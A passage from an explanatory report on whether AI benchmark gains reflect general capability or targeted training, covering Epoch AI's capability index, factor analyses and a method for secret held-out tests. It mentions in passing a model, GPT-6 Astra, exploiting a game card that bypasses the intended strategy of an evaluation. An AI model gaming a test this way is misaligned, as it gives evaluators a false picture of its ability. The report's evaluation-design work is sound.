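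C is the model's capability, its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The function σ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Much weaker models score near zero and much stronger ones near 100%, so the benchmark hardly separates models at either end. A steep slope means the tasks are similar in difficulty, so models go from failing most of them to solving most of them over a small increase in capability.

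For example, two models from a table published by Epoch AI are enough to draw a rough curve for OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the AIME competition. Gemini 2.0 Flash has an ECI of 134.61 and scored 31%, while o3 has an ECI of 144.25 and scored 84%. Reversing σ, with ln(p/(1 − p)), turns these scores into −0.80 and 1.66. The slope is therefore 2.46/9.64, or 0.255, and the difficulty is 137.7. For a model with an ECI of 140, the prediction is

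σ(0.255 × (140 − 137.7)) = σ(0.59) = 0.64

Claude Opus 4, with an ECI of 139.9, actually scored 60%, and Grok-3 mini, with an ECI of 140.1, scored 78%. Epoch AI's own curve uses all the scores, so it would differ a little from this one.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Without using release dates or training compute, a program adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope until the predicted scores matched the actual ones as closely as possible. The predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. That is a good fit for one number per model, but the program had used these same scores to estimate about 250 quantities, so the fit is weak evidence of how well the formula would predict a new benchmark.

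The errors also follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. There is a larger discrepancy in Epoch AI's table, where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Falcon-180B have nearly the same ECI (113.6 and 114.0) but scored 84% and 54% on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The Qwen model is a year newer, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models' lead on GSM8K almost disappeared once older models were trained on similar problems.

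The ECI also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves, for example, would count its skills twice. Training aimed at the benchmarks can also inflate a model's ECI score, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of this.

### The general component and "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the one that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. It does not assume a single ability, and if the benchmarks measured unrelated skills, no component would account for much more of the variation than the others.

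In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component explains about half of the variance in scores. Its weights are all positive and fairly even. The largest range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. A model that ranks high on this component therefore tends to score well across the benchmarks.

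Epoch AI checked the other components against those found in random data of the same shape. The second was borderline significant, and the rest were no larger than chance would produce. These are the second component's largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
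| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Understanding simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

Epoch AI calls this component "Claudiness" because the five models that rank highest on it are all Claude models and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Claude models were strong at agentic tasks, which take many actions to complete, and weaker at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI chose the name after seeing the result, so the analysis did not test a prediction about Claude. Still, the pattern fits Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding, and it resembles the errors in the ECI's predictions.

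Several choices in preparing the data could have affected these results, most importantly how Epoch AI handled missing scores. Few models have scores on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five models whose other scores were most similar. A model with no vision score therefore gets one typical of models at its general level, even if it can barely interpret an image. This makes the first component look larger than it is. It could also exaggerate the second, if the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models.

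Epoch AI kept only models with at least eight scores, which strengthened the correlations by favouring general-purpose models and removing specialised ones. It also kept only benchmarks created since 2023, which probably weakened the correlations by removing tests that mostly compare very old models with newer ones. GPT-5 would beat GPT-2 on almost any test, so a wide range of release dates raises every correlation. Where a model had several reasoning settings, Epoch AI used the highest score for each benchmark, so the resulting profile may combine strengths that no single setting has.

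### How much is due to release date and size

Other researchers found an even more dominant first dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used 96 model configurations with complete scores on 12 benchmarks and found that the main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, got 90% using only 19 models and five benchmarks. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies define them differently, but none of them suggests that benchmarks measure unrelated things.

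Newer models are usually better at everything, so some of this dominance only reflects when the models were released. Release date explained about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. When Zhu subtracted the time trend from every benchmark, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is uncertain and the true fall could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 points. The same correction lowered Krakauer's figure from 90% to 77%. Models released at the same time therefore still differ in their general level of performance.

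That remaining difference is weaker evidence for a single ability than it seems, since models released in the same month differ in size and in how much their developers spent on them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined the effect of size using open models with known parameter counts. The average correlation between 19 reasoning and language tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from size alone. The remaining 0.48 could come from a shared ability, or from developers with more money and better staff training their models harder on every kind of task.

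Krakauer also found that, on a set of four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. A shift towards targeted training could explain this drop, but the later group contains only four models, too few to establish a trend.

Another of Krakauer's findings has a simpler explanation than the one he gives. After he removed the first component, most of the correlations between the five benchmarks turned negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities hidden beneath the general one. But when five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, removing the first component amounts to subtracting each model's average score. A model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others, so the expected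 correlation is about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, even if what remains is pure noise.

### The deep and contingent readings

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer that raises it improves its model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities at once.

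The invented scores below show how similar the deep and contingent cases can look. In the deep half, a single ability rises by 10 points per generation, and each test measures it with an error of up to 3 points. In the contingent half, separate teams work on coding, mathematics and vision, and each team raises its own skill by 6 or 14 points per generation.

| Generation | Deep: coding | Deep: maths | Deep: vision | Contingent: coding | Contingent: maths | Contingent: vision |
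|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 28 | 31 | 33 | 34 | 26 | 34 |
| 3 | 42 | 40 | 38 | 48 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 48 | 53 | 47 | 54 | 46 | 46 |
| 5 | 60 | 58 | 62 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In the deep half, all three correlations are 0.97. In the contingent half they are 0.96, 0.96 and 0.98, although the teams' successes there are unrelated. The correlation between any two skills' gains from one generation to the next is exactly zero. In a principal component analysis, the first component would account for 98% of the variance in both halves. The difference would show only in the score on a fourth skill that no team had worked on, which would rise from about 20 to about 60 in the deep world and stay at 20 in the contingent one.

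Psychologists have had a similar dispute since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others and proposed general intelligence as the cause. As Krakauer explains, the correlations are well established, but they do not require a single cause. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on a different but overlapping sample of many small abilities. Under a later theory, mutualism, separate abilities grow together because each helps the others develop.

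Thomson's idea suggests a plausible middle position for language models. Coding and mathematics both require a model to follow long instructions, keep track of intermediate results and notice its own mistakes. Training on one would then improve performance on the other to the extent that they use the same abilities, and would help little with tasks that use few of them.

### Evidence for each reading

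The early history of language models favours the deep reading. Epoch AI notes that models trained on fairly unselected web text beat specialised systems at many language tasks without being trained specifically for them. The small difference between 0.79 and 0.68 also supports this reading somewhat. If mathematics and coding needed entirely separate work, one might expect scores on two mathematics tests to correlate much more strongly with each other than with scores on a coding test. But developers have applied RL to both fields at the same time, which would reduce the difference.

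Claudiness is modest evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI considers developers' spending on specialised training material stronger evidence. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people in the industry and describe a market in RL environments, such as copies of Excel, Airbnb and the Bloomberg terminal. A practice task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

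Other reports describe a large market. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of copied websites at about $20,000 each. Palazzolo, in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, reported a $750 million valuation for Fleet, a two-year-old company that sells copies of popular apps for training. According to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, the training-data company Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. Much of that revenue pays for experts who write and judge training material, so it covers more than spending on environments.

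If general ability transferred perfectly, a developer would have little reason to buy a copy of Excel to teach a model to use Excel, so the purchases count against the purest form of the deep reading. But they do not show that transfer is weak. Even if general ability had supplied all but the last few points of reliability, a developer might pay for those points in a product that millions of people use. The developer might also want variety, since varied training should favour general strategies. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should be similar to each other and "leverage common skills", which only makes sense if the buyer expects some transfer.

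The founder of a company that sells training environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other capabilities. That would support the contingent reading for mathematics, though the founder may have an interest in selling more elaborate products. Spending on purchased tasks is also small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, though some of that computing is used to train models on those tasks.

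### Which benchmarks end up in the data

All these analyses use benchmarks that people chose to build and that testers ran on many models. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Those criteria are sensible for an index, but developers also have good reason to train for benchmarks that are valuable and widely used. An obscure test that nobody prepares for will rarely have enough scores to be included.

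Zhu, for example, included only benchmarks with scores from at least 60 models, which excluded APEX-Agents, a test of professional work. Zhu also left MMMU-Pro out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on both it and the other tests. MMMU-Pro was the only benchmark in the collection that used images, and vision is one of the areas where Epoch AI found that models' strengths diverge. Leaving it out was reasonable because Zhu did not want to fill in missing scores, but including it might have weakened the general factor.

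Epoch AI suspects another selection effect, in which benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them. If developers then train their models to correct that weakness, scores on the new benchmark start to rise with the others, and researchers who later analyze the scores will count the benchmark as further evidence of a general dimension. Under the contingent reading, a benchmark might therefore join the general trend because it became well known.

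### Predicting scores on omitted tasks

Psychologists often assess a test by how well it predicts results that it does not include, a property called predictive validity. This is a stricter standard than correlation because the predicted score itself has to be right.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They repeatedly split the models into 55 for building a prediction method and 10 for testing it. The method used each test model's answers to a few questions from some of the tasks to predict the model's average score on each of 112 other tasks. Its average error was below 7 percentage points after 16 questions, chosen one at a time to be as informative as possible about that model, and below 6 after 128.

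The method resembles the ECI but works with individual questions and several abilities:

p = σ(α × (G + k₁A₁ + k₂A₂ + k₃A₃ − D))

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, G is the model's general ability, and A₁ to A₃ are three further abilities. Each question has its own difficulty D, slope α, and weights k₁ to k₃, which set how much it depends on each further ability. This version predicted omitted tasks better than one with a single ability, so a general dimension captures most, but not all, of the information.

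Zhu reached a similar conclusion by leaving out one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the rest. For four tests of professional and agentic work, a model's average on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with linear methods, which worked best, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees. Zhu kept the other three work-related benchmarks in the data each time, and notes that leaving out all four at once would have been a harder test.

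Kearns used the weaker models' scores on an omitted task to predict how the strongest fifth of models would score on it. Predictions from parameter count alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.16 for a method that combined parameter count with the pattern of scores on other tasks. The scores therefore contain much information about a model beyond its parameter count.

These results justify using a few benchmarks to estimate a model's scores on other well-known ones. They don't show whether the deep or the contingent reading is correct, because the omitted tasks were existing benchmarks that developers could have trained for, even though the statistical analysis left them out. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, the other 55 models had also answered the omitted questions, so the method already had estimates of how hard each question was and which abilities it drew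 on. The main analysis also excluded reasoning models, though a preliminary check suggested that the results would apply to them.

The invented contingent scores lead to the same conclusion. A straight line fitted to the first four generations, predicting vision from the average of coding and mathematics, gives 54 for the fifth generation, only 6 points below the true score of 60. The prediction is close because the vision team kept working, even though work on coding and mathematics does nothing for vision in this world.

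### An observation that would separate the readings

Correlations among known benchmarks cannot show whether gains come from scale or targeted training, however many benchmarks the analysis includes. That would require a task that developers had not trained for, either directly or through similar tasks. Epoch AI proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether its scores correlate with the general dimension, but acknowledges that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model. A secret task would partly solve this problem.

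Even then, a correlation would not be enough, because it ignores the size of the gains. Suppose that five generations score 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 on the secret task while their general ability rises in equal steps from 20 to 60. The correlation is 1, but the secret task has gained only 8 points while general ability has gained 40. The ECI formula would not reveal the problem either. It would fit the scores well by giving the task a shallow slope, as if its questions varied widely in difficulty.

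The tester therefore needs a comparison task that developers do train for and that matches the secret task in difficulty and in the spread of its questions. The tester could judge the match by how well people do on both, then give both to the same older and newer models. If scores rose nearly as much on the secret task as on the comparison task, most of the gain on the comparison task would be general. If they rose much less, most of that gain would have come from training for that kind of task.

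## How to build a test on a secret held-out task

To compare gains on a secret task with gains on a familiar one, a tester first has to decide whether to hide the answers, the questions, the format or the kind of task. Each choice leaves developers different ways to prepare.

| What the tester hides | What developers can still do | Explanation of a high score that this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Solve the published questions and train on the solutions | Recall of a published answer key |
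| Questions | Produce similar questions and train on those | Contamination |
| Format | Train the same skill in other formats | Familiarity with the way the test presents its questions |
| Kind of task | Train on a wide range of other tasks | Targeted training |

New questions can expose contamination. Truong, Wang and colleagues recall in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

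Developers can train for a secret test if they know what type of question it contains. In each ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the test-taker infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Official scores come from unpublished puzzles, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs these tests, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) how a developer could still prepare. A model invents puzzles of the same type and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, possibly over millions of puzzles.

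The foundation believes that this has happened, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence is that when Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of integers, it named the colours that ARC assigns to them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model knew the format, but weaker evidence that Google had generated practice puzzles, because the model could have learned the format from the many ARC puzzles that are public.

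Keeping the test's format secret would have removed most of the advantage that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in newer models on multiple-choice questions. But training a model on school science would still have prepared it for a science test in an unfamiliar format.

To guard against targeted training, the tester has to keep the kind of task secret. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, explained in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that psychologists assume people do not practise for intelligence tests, but AI developers can practise for any test they know about. He therefore proposed measuring "developer-aware generalization", the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. Training on other kinds of task may still help on a secret one, but the tester wants to measure that transfer.

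### Step 1: choose a task that developers have little reason to train for

The task must be scored in a way that does not depend on the tester's judgement. It should also have little commercial value, so that developers have no reason to buy or build training material for it.

Game puzzles meet both conditions, and Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) shows how to make them with little effort. A program simulates games, the chess engine Stockfish finds positions with a single best move, and the scoring software checks whether the model's move matches it exactly. The generator found about one suitable position for every five games. A tester could make a secret task by applying the same method to a game that people rarely write about. Epoch AI also recommends games on which AI systems start out weak but have no obvious obstacle to improving.

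The questions should vary widely in difficulty, because the tester has to compare several generations of models. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty separate models well within a narrow range of ability, while a wide spread covers a larger range with more noise at each level.

### Step 2: pair it with a well-known task

The public task in the pair should be one that developers probably train for. If they train for neither task, both scores will rise at the general rate, and the comparison won't detect targeted training even if such training explains most progress elsewhere.

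The partner should also resemble the secret task in its input, answers and scoring. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), for example, copies the set-up of Chess Puzzles with a game that Epoch AI does not name. But if the tasks are too similar, practice on the public one will prepare a model directly for the secret one, and targeted training will look like general improvement. *ARC-AGI-3* has a practical check to keep its own games different from one another. Two games are too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If each separate program took 1,000 lines, for example, the games would be too similar if a 900-line program could solve both.

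It is hard to match the difficulty of private tasks to that of public ones. *Continual-ARC* (2026) used AI agents to write 28 private games modeled on the public ones in ARC-AGI-3, then kept a set of 25 on which the Chinese model Kimi solved 28% of the levels, the same share as on the public games. But if Kimi had benefited from training on similar public games, this method would have selected easier private games and hidden that advantage. GLM-5.3 Flash, a model not used in the selection, also did about equally well on both sets, but it could have had the same advantage.

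People would be a better standard, though no one has played these games. Epoch AI tested five chess players on 20 puzzles each, and they scored between 40% and 75%. A score on 20 puzzles has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so a tester would need more players or more puzzles to match two tasks closely. The players should also be equally experienced at both games, or the more familiar game will seem easier than it is.

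### Step 3: record the expected score in advance

To use the ECI formula on a new task, the tester has to estimate the task's difficulty and slope. The slope strongly affects how much the expected score changes with ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises by 20 points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

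The slope should come from the public partner, since one fitted to the secret-task scores would absorb any lack of progress. Only the difficulty should come from the secret task, using the oldest model's score. Suppose that the slope is 0.09 and that the oldest model has an ECI of 130 and scores 20%. The difficulty is then 130 + ln(0.8/0.2)/0.09, or about 145.4. For a newer model with an ECI of 150, the prediction is

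σ(0.09 × (150 − 145.4)) = σ(0.41) = 0.60

The tester records this prediction before testing the newer model. The record should include the ECI values, calculated without either task, because Epoch AI warns that these values can shift as new results arrive.

The test plan should also specify how close two rates of gain must be to count as equal. Otherwise a tester with too few questions could find no significant difference and wrongly conclude that there was none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such bounds in advance. It also includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model, where finding a difference would mean the method is faulty.

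### Step 4: test successive generations under fixed conditions

Every model should get the same questions, instructions and tools. The tester should explain the rules of both the private and the public game, since models will already know the public game's rules. The choice of server may also matter. Kimi did equally well on the private and public games of *Continual-ARC* through one routing service, but on its developer's own servers it solved 27% of the private levels and 33% of the public ones. That gap is about one standard error, so it may be chance.

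Low scores may reflect poor prompting or unsuitable settings, and the same settings can favor some models over others. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models play a long board game, and the software condenses their earlier history once it reaches a set length. With a lower limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. A tester can try the same short list of settings on every model and use the best for each, as Epoch AI did for a time. The tester should choose each model's settings on separate practice questions, because picking the best of several scored runs rewards luck.

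The harness can matter even more. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a harness from Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. A tester who gave such a harness only to the newest model would mistake the harness's effect for a gain between model generations.

A model can fail a task for reasons unrelated to skill. An outside audit of Chess Puzzles found that several Claude configurations often ran out of tokens before submitting a move. Epoch AI changed the software to ask for an immediate answer in such cases and re-ran every model it could. The public partner task gives some protection against these problems, because the comparison between the two tasks remains useful if a bad setting lowers a model's results equally on both.

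Changing the rules partway through a test is riskier. GPT-6 Astra's score on Earthborne Rangers jumped when it exploited a card that bypasses much of the game's strategy, and Epoch AI then banned the card. Epoch did not re-run most of the older models, though checks on several strong ones suggested the ban made little difference to their scores. A tester measuring rates of gain should re-run every generation of models after such a change.

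### Step 5: compare the rates of gain

Raw percentages are awkward to compare because gains shrink near 0% and 100%. The tester can convert each score p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which rises in a straight line with capability under the ECI formula. The first regression describes the public task:

logit(P) = a′ + b′ × C + U

P is a model's score on the public task and C is its ECI. The slope b′ is the rate of gain, and U is the part of the public result that the ECI does not predict. The second regression describes the secret task, with S as the score and ε as the remaining error:

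logit(S) = a + b × C + c × U + ε

Including the public score alongside the ECI would make b hard to interpret, because the two measures rise together and a regression on a dozen models could hardly separate their effects. With U instead of the public score, b is the full rate of gain on the secret task and can be compared directly with b′.

These invented scores show two possible results.

| ECI | Public task | Secret task, general gains | Secret task, mostly targeted gains |
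|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 20% | 17% | 20% |
| 140 | 38% | 33% | 25% |
| 150 | 60% | 55% | 31% |
| 160 | 79% | 75% | 38% |

The slope b′ on the public task is 0.09. If the gains are general, the slope b on the secret task is also 0.09. The secret scores are always a little lower, but this difference is captured by a and means only that the secret task is harder or less familiar. If the gains are mostly targeted, b is 0.03. When the tasks match well, b/b′ estimates the general share of the public gain, which is g/(g + e) in the forecaster's terms. In this case, the share is one third. A b near zero would mean that nearly all of the public gain came from training for that kind of task.

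A clearly positive c would mean that models that beat their predicted score on the public task also tend to beat their predicted score on the secret one. This could happen because the two tasks share a narrower skill, such as planning several moves ahead, or because the test conditions favour the same models on both.

Targeted training can inflate the ECI, but this has little effect on the ratio b/b′. If it stretched the ECI scale evenly, b and b′ would shrink in the same proportion and the ratio would stay the same.

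### How many questions the test needs

A score of p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 5 points for a score of 50% on 100 questions. When two models answer separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. A newer model could therefore easily score 5 points higher without being any better.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs:

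n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

δ is the true difference that the tester wants to detect, and V is the variance of the difference on a single question. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For two independently tested models near 50%, V is 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5. Detecting a 5-point difference then takes about 1,570 questions per model.

Giving both models the same questions lowers V, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the newer model alone solves 15, the older model alone solves 10, and both get the same result on the other 75. The difference is still 5 points, but its standard error is now about 5 points instead of 7. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that on many benchmarks V is roughly p(1 − p) when models answer the same questions.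 That is half of what V would be if the models' results were independent, so about 785 questions would be enough. Wang checked this on pairs of models with fairly similar scores, and it may hold less closely for models from generations far apart.

Asking each question several times also helps, because a model may answer differently each time. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repetition cannot remove the chance variation that comes from which questions the tester wrote.

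The test in step 5 needs more questions than a simple comparison of two models, because it compares two gains and each has its own error.

| Comparison | Standard error with 100 questions per task | Smallest difference detectable 80% of the time | Questions needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, separate questions | 7 points | 20 points | 1,570 per model |
| Two models, same questions | 5 points | 14 points | 785 |
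| Secret gain against public gain, same questions for both models | 7 points | 20 points | 1,570 per task |

In the invented targeted case, the public score rises by 18 points in the first generation and the secret score by 5, a gap of 13 points. A test with 100 questions per task would probably miss that gap. Over three generations the gap grows to 41 points, which the same test would almost certainly detect. A small secret test is therefore much better for judging progress over several years than for judging the latest release.

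These figures assume that the questions are independent, but puzzles from the same simulated game may share features. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Comparing many pairs of models also produces false alarms. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for this.

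Adding questions cannot make up for having too few tasks. One developer's models may do well on a single secret task, such as a game, for reasons unrelated to how general their gains are. Ten secret tasks with 100 questions each would measure general ability better than one task with 1,000.

### What outsiders do not know about training

A tester cannot be certain that a task was held out of training, because outsiders do not know what developers trained on. A developer with no interest in the test might have included an obscure game in a large collection of practice environments. The tester can look for signs of this by asking models about the game and reading their reasoning, which is how the ARC Prize Foundation noticed Gemini's knowledge of the colours. Using several unrelated tasks also helps, since a developer is unlikely to have trained for all of them.

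If every generation has read the same few web pages about a game, all their scores may be slightly higher, but the rate of gain will hardly change. Training on the game that increases from one generation to the next is a problem, because it would raise b and make targeted gains look general. Poor prompting of the newest models would have the opposite effect. A low b is therefore stronger evidence than a high b if the test gave every model a fair chance, since undisclosed training could explain a high b.

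### How secrecy wears out

To test a closed model, the tester has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Truong and colleagues point out that this makes leaks a greater danger than in exams for people, who remember little of what they read. Chollet and colleagues handle the problem by keeping two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each for ARC-AGI-2. Commercial models are tested only on the "semi-private" set, which carries some risk of leakage. The foundation's competition uses the fully private set for its final ranking.

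A tester can ask a developer not to store the questions, but outsiders can't easily confirm that the developer complied. It is more reliable to test all existing generations of models within a few days. A finished model cannot have trained on questions that its developer received later, so a leak would affect only future models. This works only if the model versions are fixed and developers still offer the old ones. Testers can also run open-weight models on their own computers.

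Leaks can happen on the tester's side too. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a perfect run on the public ARC-AGI-3 games that was invalid because source code had leaked. A model with tools should have no access to the test's files, or to the internet if it could identify the game there.

Repeated use weakens the test even if no question leaks. If developers can submit many versions of a model and see each score, they can release the version that happens to suit the test. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and published only the strongest. A tester can limit submissions and replace questions regularly. But new questions of the same kind do not restore secrecy once developers have identified the task, so *The true test dataset for a generalised task* recommends keeping several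 distinct test sets in reserve and using them sparingly.

An unused set can also help test whether the old questions have leaked. A leak is likely if a new model does much better on the old questions than on unused ones of the same kind and difficulty.

### What to publish and what to keep private

The more a tester hides, the less able outsiders are to check whether the answer key is right, the instructions are clear or the task measures anything of interest. They also have to trust the tester's motives. Truong and colleagues give the example of Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and also sells training data to developers, so its clients' training material may resemble its tests.

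They propose publishing a benchmark's design and keeping its content private, including the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules. The design covers what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, the American college admissions test, works roughly like this. Its current questions are confidential, but the College Board publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US standards institute NIST likewise tests face-recognition software on secret images and publishes detailed results.

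Using questions that developers haven't seen is a good answer to contamination, but it does not fully solve the problem of targeted training. A published design normally tells developers what kind of task to expect. Many students prepare for the SAT without seeing the questions in advance, and a developer could do the same on a much larger scale. A tester who wants to keep the kind of task secret must also withhold part of the design.

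The tester can still publish details such as the general class of task, the method for generating questions, the statistical plan and the predicted scores. From the description "a board game with a single best move in each position", outsiders can learn roughly what the test involves without learning which game it uses. But developers could use even this much detail to prepare for the test by training their models on board games.

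An independent auditor can examine the secret material. Epoch AI hired the auditing organisation Generality Labs to review Earthborne Rangers, and the auditors found a bug in the game software and signs that the set-up held models back. If the secret task and its public partner run on the same software, outsiders can also inspect that software and reproduce the public half of the results.

A tester can also prove later that nobody changed the test, by publishing a cryptographic hash of the questions, answers and predictions before testing begins. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice nobody can produce a different file with the same code. After retiring the task, the tester publishes the files so that anyone can recompute the hash and examine the questions. Outsiders have to wait until then because publishing the files ends the task's secrecy.

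## How models have done on new, private and secret tasks

Most of the tests researchers have run hide less than a secret task would, but they can still rule out some explanations of a high score. They range from new questions for old benchmarks to previously unsolved problems.

### New questions for old benchmarks

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, written by people without help from language models. When other people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they were right 21.83% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.36 new problems or 4.07 old ones, so the new set was slightly easier, if anything.

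Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had memorised some of that text. But memorisation did not account for most of their ability. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems.

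Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the training data only for its largest model. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the answers.

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) held new questions to a stricter standard than GSM1k met. They wrote a new set, which they call a retro-holdout, for part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The new questions had to be indistinguishable from the originals to both people and a trained classifier, as varied in meaning, and equally hard for models older than TruthfulQA. Of 20 newer models, some scored as much as 16 points lower on the new questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 11.1 for GPT-4, so leading closed models showed a gap here that they had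 not shown on GSM1k.

The check on difficulty is the weakest of the four. It used three old models, and for two of them the margin of error was 7 or 8 points. Old, weak models might also score equally badly on two sets of questions even if one set is harder for a stronger model. Some of the 16 points could therefore come from harder questions.

Neither experiment would detect practice on similar material. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment, the newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K came mostly from such practice. Those models could still have scored as high on GSM1k as on GSM8K.

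### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, SWE-bench Verified, a leading coding benchmark, had become unreliable. It contains 500 real bugs from 12 public software projects, and a model passes if its fix satisfies the tests that came with the original human fix. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

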